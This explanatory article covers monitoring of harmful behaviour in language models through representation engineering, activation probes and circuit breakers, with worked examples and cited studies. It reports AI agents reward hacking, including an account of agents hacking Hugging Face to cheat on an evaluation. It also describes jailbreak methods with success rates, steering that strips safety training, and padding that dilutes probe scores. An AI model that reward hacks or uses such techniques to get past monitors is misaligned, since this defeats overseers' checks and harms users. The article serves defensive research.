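# Monitoring harmful behaviour inside language models: representation engineering, activation probes and circuit breakers

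## What does it mean to monitor a language model from the inside?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one small piece of text at a time, computing many thousands of intermediate numbers to choose each piece. The user never sees these numbers, but they carry information about what the user asked and what the model is going to write. Monitoring a model from the inside means running a small classifier on these numbers as the model works, and raising an alert or stopping the answer when they resemble the numbers that accompany harmful text. A related group of safeguards, called circuit breakers, mostly works by retraining the model so that the processing behind a harmful answer breaks down.

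Both add to older protections that work on text. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run separate programs that screen what users type and what the model writes.

### Harmful behaviour, refusal and jailbreaks

"Harmful behaviour" covers two different problems. In the first, a model helps with a user's harmful request, such as one for working malware or advice on a biological weapon. In the second, the model starts the misconduct itself. Goodfire, a company that specialises in the inner workings of models, opens *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) with an extreme case. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Researchers call such conduct reward hacking, which means collecting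 the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. Monitoring should also detect less dramatic failures, including plain mistakes and unauthorised actions, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, citing an incident during AISI's own tests.

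The two problems place different demands on a monitor. Someone who asks for malware wants a usable answer, so the harm normally shows in the text, but a model that cheats on a task may write nothing suspicious. According to *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), capable language models may spot harmful output well enough, but other misbehaviour may leave less trace in the text, and the hope is that the model's internal state will reveal it.

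Developers rely first on refusal training to stop models from helping with harmful requests. People judge which responses are safe, and developers then adjust the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to make safe responses more likely. This works for most plain requests, but much less well against a jailbreak, an input or manipulation that gets the model to give help it would otherwise refuse.

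Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, measured how often two small open models complied with harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of requests when asked directly, and with 44.5% when the researchers appended a string of characters found by automated search. It complied with 84.9% when they wrote the opening words of its answer, a technique called prefilling. Prefilling works because the model continues whatever text is there, and once a harmful answer has begun, the model has difficulty switching to a refusal. The researchers argue that refusal training steers the model into a refusal at the outset but leaves intact its ability to produce the harmful answer.

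One response is adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the training data. The same paper tested a version of another open model, Mistral-7B, that had been trained this way against the character-string attack. That attack then succeeded only 7.8% of the time, but prefilling still succeeded 46.9% of the time. These 2024 figures are for small models and are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed on current systems. The problem is more general, though, because developers can only train against attacks that somebody has already thought of. This limitation has led to interest in safeguards that respond to the harmful answer itself, whatever attack produced it.

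### One request on its way through a model

Suppose a user types "Write a phishing email from a bank". Software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model has a table that contains a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B, $d$ is 4,096. The model looks up the vector for each token in the sentence and starts its computation from these vectors (*Curved Inference*, 2025).

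The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update in a form close to this:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector for one token after layer $\ell$. The attention part brings in information from that token and the tokens before it. The feed-forward part, or MLP, works on that one position alone. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to, so early layers can pass information to later ones.

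An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. Attention in these models uses only the current and earlier tokens, so activations at later tokens can reflect more context. In the example, the activation at "email" can reflect the earlier word "phishing", but the activation at "Write" cannot.

At the last layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

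$$z = W \, \operatorname{norm}(h_{\text{last}}), \qquad P(\text{next token is } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The norm step rescales the vector, and the matrix $W$ converts it into one score $z_i$ per vocabulary entry. The fraction on the right, the softmax function, turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one, so an answer of 300 tokens produces about 300 new activations at each of the 32 layers.

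A safeguard can check the input text before the model starts, the activations while it runs, or the output text as it appears. An agent's output includes tool calls and often a chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. A text classifier is a separate model that judges the input, the output or both together. It can be precise and can hold back an answer until the check is done, but calling a second model frequently adds expense and delay. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) contrasts this approach with an activation monitor, which reuses computation that the model has already done and can score every token as the model runs. The core of the monitor is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest probe for Llama-3-8B has 4,097 learned numbers, while the model itself has eight billion.

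Can activations reveal anything that the text does not? The model computes them from the text, so about the text they cannot contain more than the text does. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, faced the same puzzle with image models and stated it through the data processing inequality. If $Y$ depends on $X$, and $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

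$$I(X;Z) \leq I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Later layers can lose information about the original image but never add any. What they change is its form. Alain and Bengio's illustration is a photograph of a lion next to a raw listing of an image file's bytes. The listing contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time.

This means that a strong enough text classifier could in principle find anything about the request that a probe finds, though it would need more compute. But activations depend on the monitored model's weights as well as the text, so they might contain signs of that model's tendencies that no monitor could recover from the text alone. Whether this helps in practice is unsettled. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* cites recent studies in which predictors that used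 activations did not consistently outperform those that used only text.

### Reading and control

A monitor reads activations and leaves them as they are. The simplest kind computes

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers learned by the probe, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. Control means changing the activations, for instance by adding a vector $v$ to them during the computation,

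$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength, or by retraining the model so that it produces different activations in the first place. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, brought the two under one name. Representation engineering, or RepE, looks for representations, the patterns in activations that encode a concept such as honesty or harmfulness, by comparing activations on contrasting inputs, and then uses them for reading or for control.

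Both uses rely on the idea that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) call this a hypothesis in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*. The evidence they survey is much stronger for the claim that some concepts correspond to directions than for the claim that all do.

A probe that predicts harmfulness from a model's activations shows that the two are correlated. The model may not use the pattern the probe has found, so altering that pattern may not change the model's behaviour. Alain and Bengio, for example, attached probes to a network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, when its weights were still random. Moving the probe from the raw image to those random layers cut its error from 8% to 2%, although the network had learned nothing. To show that a representation matters to the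 model, researchers have to alter it and see whether the behaviour changes. A monitor does not need that proof, but the correlation it relies on must hold for new users and under attack.

Circuit breakers are mainly a form of control. The chief method, representation rerouting, trains the model to move its activations on harmful text away from their original direction, so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent as the model writes it. Because the safeguard is in the weights, it adds no computation when the model runs. The term can also cover monitoring, however. The 2024 paper that introduced circuit breakers describes techniques that "monitor or remap" representations, and it includes an experiment in which a probe checks every token of the answer and replaces the whole answer with a refusal if it flags one. Software engineers use the term for a switch that cuts out a component when it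 keeps failing. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes a software library for running probes, seems to use it in this third sense.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A probe produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score triggers action. That cut-off is the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor screens 10,000 conversations of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
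|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false negative rate is the remaining 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even at this low rate, more than half of the 189 alerts concern innocent users, because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. With a higher threshold, the monitor might flag 75 of the harmful conversations and 10 of the harmless ones. It would miss more harmful conversations, but most of its alerts would be correct. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* treats high recall at a low false positive rate as most important, on the grounds that a service that blocks too many conversations becomes unusable.

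A false-positive rate per token is not comparable to a rate per conversation. If a monitor checks each token separately and wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 26% of harmless answers that are 300 tokens long. The real figure would usually be lower because neighbouring tokens tend to produce similar scores.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful output, and it measures the whole system. Suppose the 100 harmful conversations are all jailbreak attempts, and the model without a monitor would produce the harmful output in 40 of them. If the monitor stops 36 of those 40 in time, the attack success rate drops from 40% to 4%. The other 60 attempts fail whether or not the monitor flags them, so recall and attack success rate can change separately.

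Any safeguard can stop every attack by blocking everything, so a fair comparison has to hold over-refusal (refusing or blocking legitimate requests) constant. In their 2024 experiment with halting probes, Zou and colleagues set the probe's threshold to match the rerouted model's over-refusal rate on ordinary chatbot conversations, which was 6.2% in the Llama tests. They then compared how well the two resisted attack.

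Many papers also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It requires no choice of threshold, which is convenient but can mislead, because it gives weight to thresholds no operator would accept, such as one that flags a fifth of all harmless traffic. Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ widely in recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

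### From diagnostic tool to safeguard

Researchers first used probes to study networks. In 2016, Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers placed throughout a model, which take measurements without influencing it. On ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, their probes misclassified 99% of pictures when reading the raw input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. In 2023, representation engineering extended this approach to concepts such as honesty and harmfulness in language models, and added ways to control those concepts as well as read them. Circuit breakers grew out of that work in 2024. By 2025, researchers had trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which also describes fitting probes to Google's models. In October 2026, activation probes appeared as "Layer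 0", beneath several more resource-intensive layers of review, in the internal monitoring system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Wider adoption has been slower. Most tools for reading activations came out of offline research, and Khatri notes that they do not run inside the software that serves live traffic.

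## How does representation engineering find a harmful concept in a model?

Representation engineering finds a concept by comparing activations on contrasting texts and looking for the direction in which the two groups differ. In 2023, Zou and colleagues set out a procedure for this, which they named Linear Artificial Tomography after brain scanning, and called the resulting direction a reading vector. A reading vector can serve as a simple monitor once a threshold is added.

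### From contrasting texts to a score

The procedure starts with choosing texts. To find a concept that the model recognises in what it reads, such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues ask it how much truthfulness each text contains, using a template that ends just before the answer. To find something that the model does, such as lying, they put the same statement after two opposite instructions, for example to pretend to be an honest person and to pretend to be a dishonest one. Between 5 and 128 pairs were usually enough. Ideally the two texts in a pair differ only in the concept, because the resulting direction will also reflect any other consistent difference.

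The researchers must also choose where to read the activations. For a concept, they read by default at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer the template's question. For a process such as lying, they read at every token of the response. The position can affect accuracy considerably. In one test, the researchers gave LLaMA-2-Chat-7B descriptions of everyday scenarios and used the reading vector to pick out the more pleasant ones. When the prompt included a user's remark suggesting a random answer, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the word "happiness" in the template. Directions also differ between layers, so the researchers compute one for each layer and use a few labelled examples to choose among them.

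They then subtract the activations within each pair and scale every difference to length one:

$$d_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{\lVert h_i^{+} - h_i^{-} \rVert}$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the text with the concept and $h_i^{-}$ is the activation for the paired text without it. The reading vector $v$ is the first principal component of the differences between these pairs, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) normally begins by subtracting the average. If every difference ran from harmless to harmful, the average would be the harmful direction, and subtracting it would remove that direction. The researchers prevent this for processes by reversing the sign of every second difference. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so labelled examples are needed to determine which end means "harmful".

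The score of a new activation $h$ is its dot product with the reading vector, after the same rescaling that the researchers applied to the training activations:

$$s = h \cdot v$$

Comparing two texts only requires checking which scores higher, but a monitor needs a threshold because it has to classify each text on its own.

### A worked example

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests produce (3,1) and (4,2), and two harmless ones produce (1,1) and (2,2). Pairing them in that order and subtracting the harmless activation from the harmful one gives (2,0) for both pairs, which becomes (1,0) after scaling. Reversing one of the differences gives (1,0) and (-1,0), which vary only in the first number, so the reading vector is (1,0).

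The dot product of an activation with (1,0) is the activation's first number. The harmful requests score 3 and 4, with a mean of 3.5, and the harmless ones score 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5. The threshold halfway between the means is 2.5. A new activation of (3.2, 0.5) scores 3.2, which is above the threshold, so the monitor flags it.

A simpler method, the difference of means, skips the principal components and subtracts one group's average from the other's:

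$$v = \operatorname{mean}(h^{+}) - \operatorname{mean}(h^{-})$$

In the example, the difference between the means is (3.5, 1.5) − (1.5, 1.5) = (2, 0), the same direction as before. This difference does not depend on how the texts are paired, but the principal component does. If (3, 1) is paired with (2, 2) and (4, 2) with (1, 1), the principal component tilts to about (0.97, −0.23).

Logistic regression uses the labels more directly, adjusting $w$ and $b$ until $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is close to 1 for harmful examples and close to 0 for harmless ones. On these four points, with enough training, its direction approaches (0.71, −0.71). This direction separates the groups better than (1, 0), leaving a gap of 1.41 between them instead of 1. The second number helps even though its average is the same in both groups, because the two numbers rise together within each group and subtracting one from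 the other cancels variation unrelated to harm.

But logistic regression's direction describes the difference between harmful and harmless activations less accurately. Moving two units from the harmless point (1,1) along (1,0) leads to (3,1), one of the harmful examples. Moving the same distance along logistic regression's direction, (0.71, −0.71), leads to about (2.41, −0.41), which is unlike any of the four examples. This matters when researchers try to change the model's behaviour, but not when they only monitor it.

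### The 2023 harmfulness experiment

Zou and colleagues applied the procedure to harmful requests in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. They took 64 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a dataset written for testing safeguards, and 64 harmless ones from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. They paired harmful with harmless instructions and computed the reading vector from the differences. Using this vector, they classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy.

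The researchers then added two jailbreaks to the instructions. The first was a request to begin the answer with words of agreement, and the second was a string of characters found by automated search. Vicuna refused 99% of harmful instructions without a jailbreak, 65% with the first and 16% with the second. The reading vector's accuracy stayed above 90% in all three cases. They concluded that the model still represented these requests as harmful and that something else made it comply.

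This result was encouraging for monitoring because it suggested that a probe could catch requests that got past refusal training. But the test was small and covered only one model, and neither jailbreak was designed to evade the reading vector. The two collections differ in more than harmfulness, so the vector may partly reflect dangerous-sounding topics. Accuracy of 90% would also be far too low for a busy service, where most conversations are harmless.

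Later work found that some jailbreaks do hide the harm, at least at first. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the difference of means to find two directions in Llama-3.1-8B, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They read harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal just after it, at a token of the chat template. In the later layers the two directions were nearly perpendicular, so one signal could change without the other. Three types of successful jailbreak affected them differently:

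| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Harmfulness during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A monitor that read only the prompt would probably miss the reworded and disguised requests. The harmfulness signal returned once the model was writing the harmful answer, but it was weaker for requests disguised as code. This is a good reason to keep scoring tokens while the model writes, as streaming probes do.

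### Does the model use the direction?

A reading vector can be accurate even if the model doesn't use it. In the two-number example, suppose only the second number affects whether later layers produce a refusal. The first number would still separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, but changing it would not affect the answer.

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence that a direction in a model's activations represents a concept. Accuracy on new examples shows that the direction correlates with the concept. Manipulation strengthens or weakens the activations along the direction to test whether it influences behaviour. Termination removes the direction and measures how much performance suffers, to test whether the model needs it. Recovery removes the concept completely and then restores only the direction, to test whether it is sufficient. Most of their experiments were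 of the first two kinds.

To remove a direction, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

In the example, (3,1) and (1,1) both become (0,1), and (4,2) and (2,2) both become (0,2), which leaves no difference between the harmful requests and the harmless ones.

The researchers compared five ways of finding a direction in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, again using everyday scenarios that differed in how pleasant they were. For the manipulation test, they cut 250 scenarios off midway and had the model continue each twice, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. A separate classifier checked whether adding the vector had produced the more positive continuation.

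The direction found by logistic regression had the highest accuracy but hardly changed what the model wrote. A direction taken from two words, "love" and "hate", predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, presumably because the same information was still available along other directions. PCA did well on all three tests (prediction, steering and removal), and the difference of means did best overall. Detection and control may therefore need different directions, and high accuracy is poor evidence that a direction will be useful for control.

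There is now causal evidence for harmfulness as well. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing activations for harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction led models to treat the instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. The paper's online summary also describes models refusing requests that they internally judged to be harmless. A monitor built by contrasting refused requests with answered ones could therefore detect refusal instead of harm.

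### From reading to steering

The manipulation test is itself a form of control called steering, which adds a multiple of the reading vector $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. With $v = (1,0)$ and $\alpha = 2$, the harmless activation (1,1) becomes (3,1), so later layers receive the same activation that a harmful request would have produced.

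Steering can also undo safety training. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B complied with none of 500 harmful instructions until Zou and colleagues added a vector for happiness to its activations, after which it complied with all of them. An attacker would need access to the model's activations, which anyone running an open model has.

The same researchers tried to make Vicuna refuse more reliably by strengthening its harmfulness signal. Adding the harmfulness vector to everything can make harmless requests look harmful too. They therefore also tested a conditional version, which pushes each activation further in the direction it already leans:

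$$h' = h + \operatorname{sign}(h \cdot v)\, v$$

They tested both on 500 new instructions, half of them harmful. Each cell gives the share of harmful instructions that the model refused, followed by the share of harmless ones that it followed:

| | No jailbreak | Manual jailbreak | Automated string |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 99% / 94% | 65% / 98% | 16% / 98% |
| Vector always added | 99% / 86% | 78% / 95% | 81% / 92% |
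| Conditional steering | 99% / 88% | 84% / 96% | 83% / 92% |

Conditional steering raised refusals under the automated attack from 16% to 83%, so the model evidently had a usable harmfulness signal that it was not acting on. Steering also increased over-refusal. Without a jailbreak, the model failed to follow 12% of harmless instructions, up from 6%.

Another drawback of a reading vector is that it pushes every input in the same direction. Zou and colleagues also tried contrast vectors, which they compute for each input by running the model on it with two opposite instructions and subtracting one set of activations from the other. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, contrast vectors for honesty raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B from 35.9% to 54.0%, compared with 42.4% for a reading vector. They also needed more than three times as much computation. LoRRA,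 a fine-tuning method from the same paper, and representation rerouting both avoid most of this extra computation by training the change into the model's weights.

### How reliable are these directions?

Some weaknesses were visible from the start. An activation has thousands of numbers, but the procedure may use only a few dozen examples. Zou and colleagues noticed that a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average, when the examples happened to share a superficial feature and the first principal component captured that feature instead of the concept.

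Later work has questioned their preference for principal component analysis (PCA). Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* and point out that the direction of greatest variation need not be the one that separates the two groups. Bartoszcze and colleagues report that PCA was not the best choice in direct comparisons, and that averaging the differences between contrasting prompts was the most reliable of the simple steering methods. Averaging over more examples also tends to give better directions than using a single pair.

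But no formula can correct for badly chosen examples. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe a "truthful" dataset made up mostly of simple sentences, whose vector may steer a model towards simple sentences instead of true ones. Closely matched pairs reduce this risk, and Wehner and colleagues recommend them when they are available. The direction can also pick up the layout of the examples. If the correct option is always labelled "A", the direction may encode the letter, so researchers have to randomise the order of the options.

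Steering is less dependable than early demonstrations suggested. In some datasets that Bartoszcze and colleagues discuss, steering moved nearly half of the examples in the opposite direction to the one intended. Some interventions that worked on multiple-choice questions failed when the model wrote freely, and steering too strongly made the text incoherent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports that the effect varied from one input to the next and that vectors transferred poorly when the prompt changed.

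A monitor reads the activations without changing them, so it avoids the side effects of steering. However, problems with the examples used to find the direction still affect it. If the direction also captures the style of those examples, the monitor will give misleading scores on conversations written in another style, and no one will be able to detect the error from the scores alone.

Successful steering can show that a direction influences a model, but not that it is the one direction in which the model encodes the concept. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that steering vectors kept 95–100% of their original effect after researchers added perpendicular components to them, so many different directions can produce almost the same behaviour. The researchers warn that such vectors can mix stable signals with accidental correlations, which makes them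 less reliable for tracking how a deployed system changes over time.

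## How is a monitor built that scores every token as the model writes?

A reading vector turns one activation into one score, so a 300-token answer produces 300 scores. A live monitor has to detect harm from these scores before the model finishes writing. To build one, developers collect labelled conversations, choose which layers to read, train a probe to score each token, combine the scores over time and set a threshold for raising an alert. Deciding how to combine the scores and which stretches of text to label as harmful is harder than scoring a single token.

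Three developers described designs in 2026 that differ at almost every step. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Anthropic's Claude models to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* detect cyberattack requests in user prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* presents the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI trained to detect misuse of its model Beam during long sessions with software tools.

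### Collecting labelled conversations

Each training example is a text with a label, usually 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Developers run the text through the monitored model and train the probe on the resulting activations. The text can come from another source. Some of the Iris conversations came from other models, and the researchers ran them through Beam to obtain Beam's activations. This made the probe somewhat less accurate. On conversations that Beam had generated, a probe trained on DeepSeek V4.1's conversations scored 0.897, while one trained on Beam's own scored 0.926. These scores are partial AUROCs, which cover only false positive rates up to 10% and are reported on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1.

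The harmless training examples need as much care as the harmful ones. A request to find weaknesses in a server may come from its owner or from an attacker, so Google's training data includes "hard negatives", harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks. Without them, a probe could score well in training by reacting to any mention of hacking.

The Iris training set contains 52,387 conversations. Some came from deployment, some from data vendors and some from an automated red teamer, a model that tries to get an agent to carry out a harmful goal and can go back and try another approach when the agent refuses. Because the agent may keep refusing, the labels have to describe what it did, not just the goal it was given. A probe trained only on the red teamer's conversations scored 0.698 on those from deployment and vendors. Training on a set of about the same size drawn from all the sources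 raised that score to 0.836 and barely changed the score on the red teamer's conversations.

Long conversations are hard to train on because they produce so many activations. One layer of Beam produces 5,120 numbers per token, or about 100 million for a 20,000-token conversation. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving saved activations to and from slower storage took far longer than computing them again, so they recomputed them during training. Google's researchers loaded their activations once and trained only on shorter inputs, because training on long ones raised the cost more than tenfold. Their probes therefore had to work on inputs much longer than any in the training data, so the researchers redesigned how the probe combines its scores.

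### Choosing layers and scoring a token

Most designs read activations somewhere between the first and last layers, because early layers have combined little information from different words and the last layers are close to choosing the next token. Google's probes use one layer from the middle of the model. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested probes at several depths of a GPT-4o model and found that they worked best about three-quarters of the way through. The Iris researchers compared three layers on held-out validation data and chose layer 26. Cunningham and colleagues instead join the activations from every layer into one vector, which worked better for them than using fewer layers.

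The linear probe then gives token $t$ the score

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

where $h_t$ is the activation, or the joined activations, at that token. This is the probe formula from earlier without the final squeeze into a probability. In this form, known as a logit, 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, −2 to about 12% and +6 to 99.8%.

A linear probe adds up separate contributions, so it cannot express that two signals are harmful only in combination. The Google and Iris designs allow for this by first passing the activation through a small neural network. In Iris, this network turns the 5,120 numbers at each token into 64 features:

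$$y_t = \operatorname{GELU}(A \operatorname{norm}(h_t) + c)$$

The matrix $A$ and vector $c$ are learned. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.

Neither kind of score uses the probe's earlier scores. The activation $h_t$ reflects earlier text, but at this stage the probe has no record of how suspicious the conversation has been.

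### Combining the scores

The simplest way to get one verdict for a text of $n$ tokens is to average all the scores:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$$

Averaging the token scores fails when the harm takes up a small part of a long text. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains 980 harmless ones that score −2 and 20 adjacent harmful ones that score +6. The mean is (980 × −2 + 20 × 6) / 1,000 = −1.84. With a threshold of zero, the monitor misses the harmful passage, although the probe scored every token in it correctly. An attacker could exploit this by padding a request with harmless text.

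Taking the highest single score would catch the passage, but it would also raise an alarm whenever one harmless token happened to score +6. A sliding-window mean is a compromise that averages only the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}$$

The max of rolling means is the highest value this average reaches in the text, $\max_t \bar{s}_t$. With $M = 10$, the highest-scoring window in the example lies wholly inside the harmful passage and has a mean of +6. A window with one token at +6 and nine at −2 has a mean of (6 − 18) / 10 = −1.2, so it doesn't trigger an alarm.

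The window requires the monitor to store the last $M$ scores for every conversation in progress. An exponential moving average, or EMA, stores a single number and updates it at each token:

$$e_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\, e_{t-1}$$

In an exponential moving average of the token scores, a score from $k$ tokens ago has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$, so its influence fades but never reaches zero. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed this for probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, and Google's tests follow them in setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 and taking the highest value the average reaches. At that setting, the four most recent tokens carry 94% of the weight.

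The table shows each method applied to the text with the 20-token harmful passage and to a harmless text of the same length with one spike at +6. The moving averages start at −2.

| Method | What it stores | Harmful passage | Lone spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | Sum and count | −1.84 | −1.99 |
| Highest token | Highest score so far | +6 | +6 |
| Highest 10-token mean | Last 10 scores and highest mean | +6 | −1.2 |
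| Highest EMA, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Current and highest average | +6.0 | +2 |
| Highest EMA, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Current and highest average | +5.0 | −1.2 |

The fast average gives a false alarm on the spike. The slow average behaves much like the 10-token window, and both cross zero at the third harmful token. More smoothing would prevent more false alarms but let the model write more of a harmful answer before the alert.

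### Learning which tokens matter

These averages treat a comma and the name of a poison alike. An attention probe learns how much weight each token deserves. Each of its $H$ heads has two learned vectors, $q_k$ to set the weight and $v_k$ to measure harm:

$$S_t = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q_k \cdot y_j}\,(v_k \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q_k \cdot y_j}}$$

Because the vectors $q_k$ and $v_k$ are fixed after training, the monitor doesn't need to go back over the whole text at every token. It can keep one running total for the numerator and another for the denominator, and add one term to each as a token arrives.

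An attention probe retains something from every token it has seen, so dilution is still possible. In the 1,000-token example with one head, each harmful token needs more than 16 times the weight of a harmless one to bring the score above zero. If the text is 10,000 tokens long and the harmful passage is still 20, it needs more than 166 times the weight. Attention probes trained on short inputs also raised too many false alarms on long ones, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Its MultiMax design replaces the weighted average with the highest value for each head:

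$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

Extra harmless text cannot pull this score down. MultiMax stores one number per head, but with a single head it has the same weakness as the highest-token rule, since one stray token can set it off. Google's max of rolling means attention probe goes back to short windows and uses the attention weights inside them:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} a_j}, \qquad S = \max_t \bar{v}_t$$

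Here $v_j$ is a token's harm value, $a_j$ is its attention weight and $w$ is the window length in tokens. By default, the probe has 10 heads and $w$ is 10. It needs to store only the values and weights from the current window and the highest average so far.

Google developed these designs to check prompts. They can also run while the model writes, but the monitor then keeps the highest value so far, updating it at each token, so the score can never fall. This is a problem if the monitor should raise an alert at a harmful request and clear it once the model has refused, but not if the first alert ends the conversation.

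### A probe with a learned memory

Iris uses a recurrent probe, which carries a list of numbers from token to token and learns when to change them. Its type of recurrent network, the minGRU, updates this memory $m_t$ as follows:

$$g_t = \sigma(W_g y_t + b_g), \qquad \tilde{m}_t = W_m y_t + b_m$$

$$m_t = (1-g_t) \odot m_{t-1} + g_t \odot \tilde{m}_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the lists number by number. The gate $g_t$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. A value near 0 keeps the old number, and a value near 1 replaces it with the new candidate from $\tilde{m}_t$. A linear formula, $s_t = w \cdot m_t + b$, then turns the memory into a score.

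If the gate were a constant $\alpha$, each number in the memory would be an exponential moving average. Because the gate instead depends on the current token, the probe can keep a sign of malicious intent for thousands of tokens or drop it quickly when the subject changes. Iris's memory has 128 numbers, however long the conversation becomes.

The fixed size saves computation in long sessions. The researchers also tested global attention, which compares each new token with every earlier one. By their formula, this takes about 103 million operations for the 100,000th token of a conversation, roughly 150 times as many as the recurrent probe. It detected harmful passages about as well as the recurrent probe did.

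### When one label covers a whole exchange

Training adjusts the probe to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. For a score $s$ and label $y$, the usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

$$\ell(s,y) = -y\log\sigma(s) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(s))$$

The difficulty is that Cunningham and colleagues have one label for each exchange, meaning a user's input and the model's answer, while the probe must score every token. Consider two exchanges that open with the same harmless chemistry question. One goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent and the other stays harmless. If every token inherits the label of its exchange, the shared opening counts as harmful in the first and harmless in the second. For a predicted probability $p$, the average loss on it is

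$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. Training therefore pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% on text that contains nothing harmful. What it learns there is how often such openings lead to harm, whereas a streaming monitor needs to know whether harm has occurred yet.

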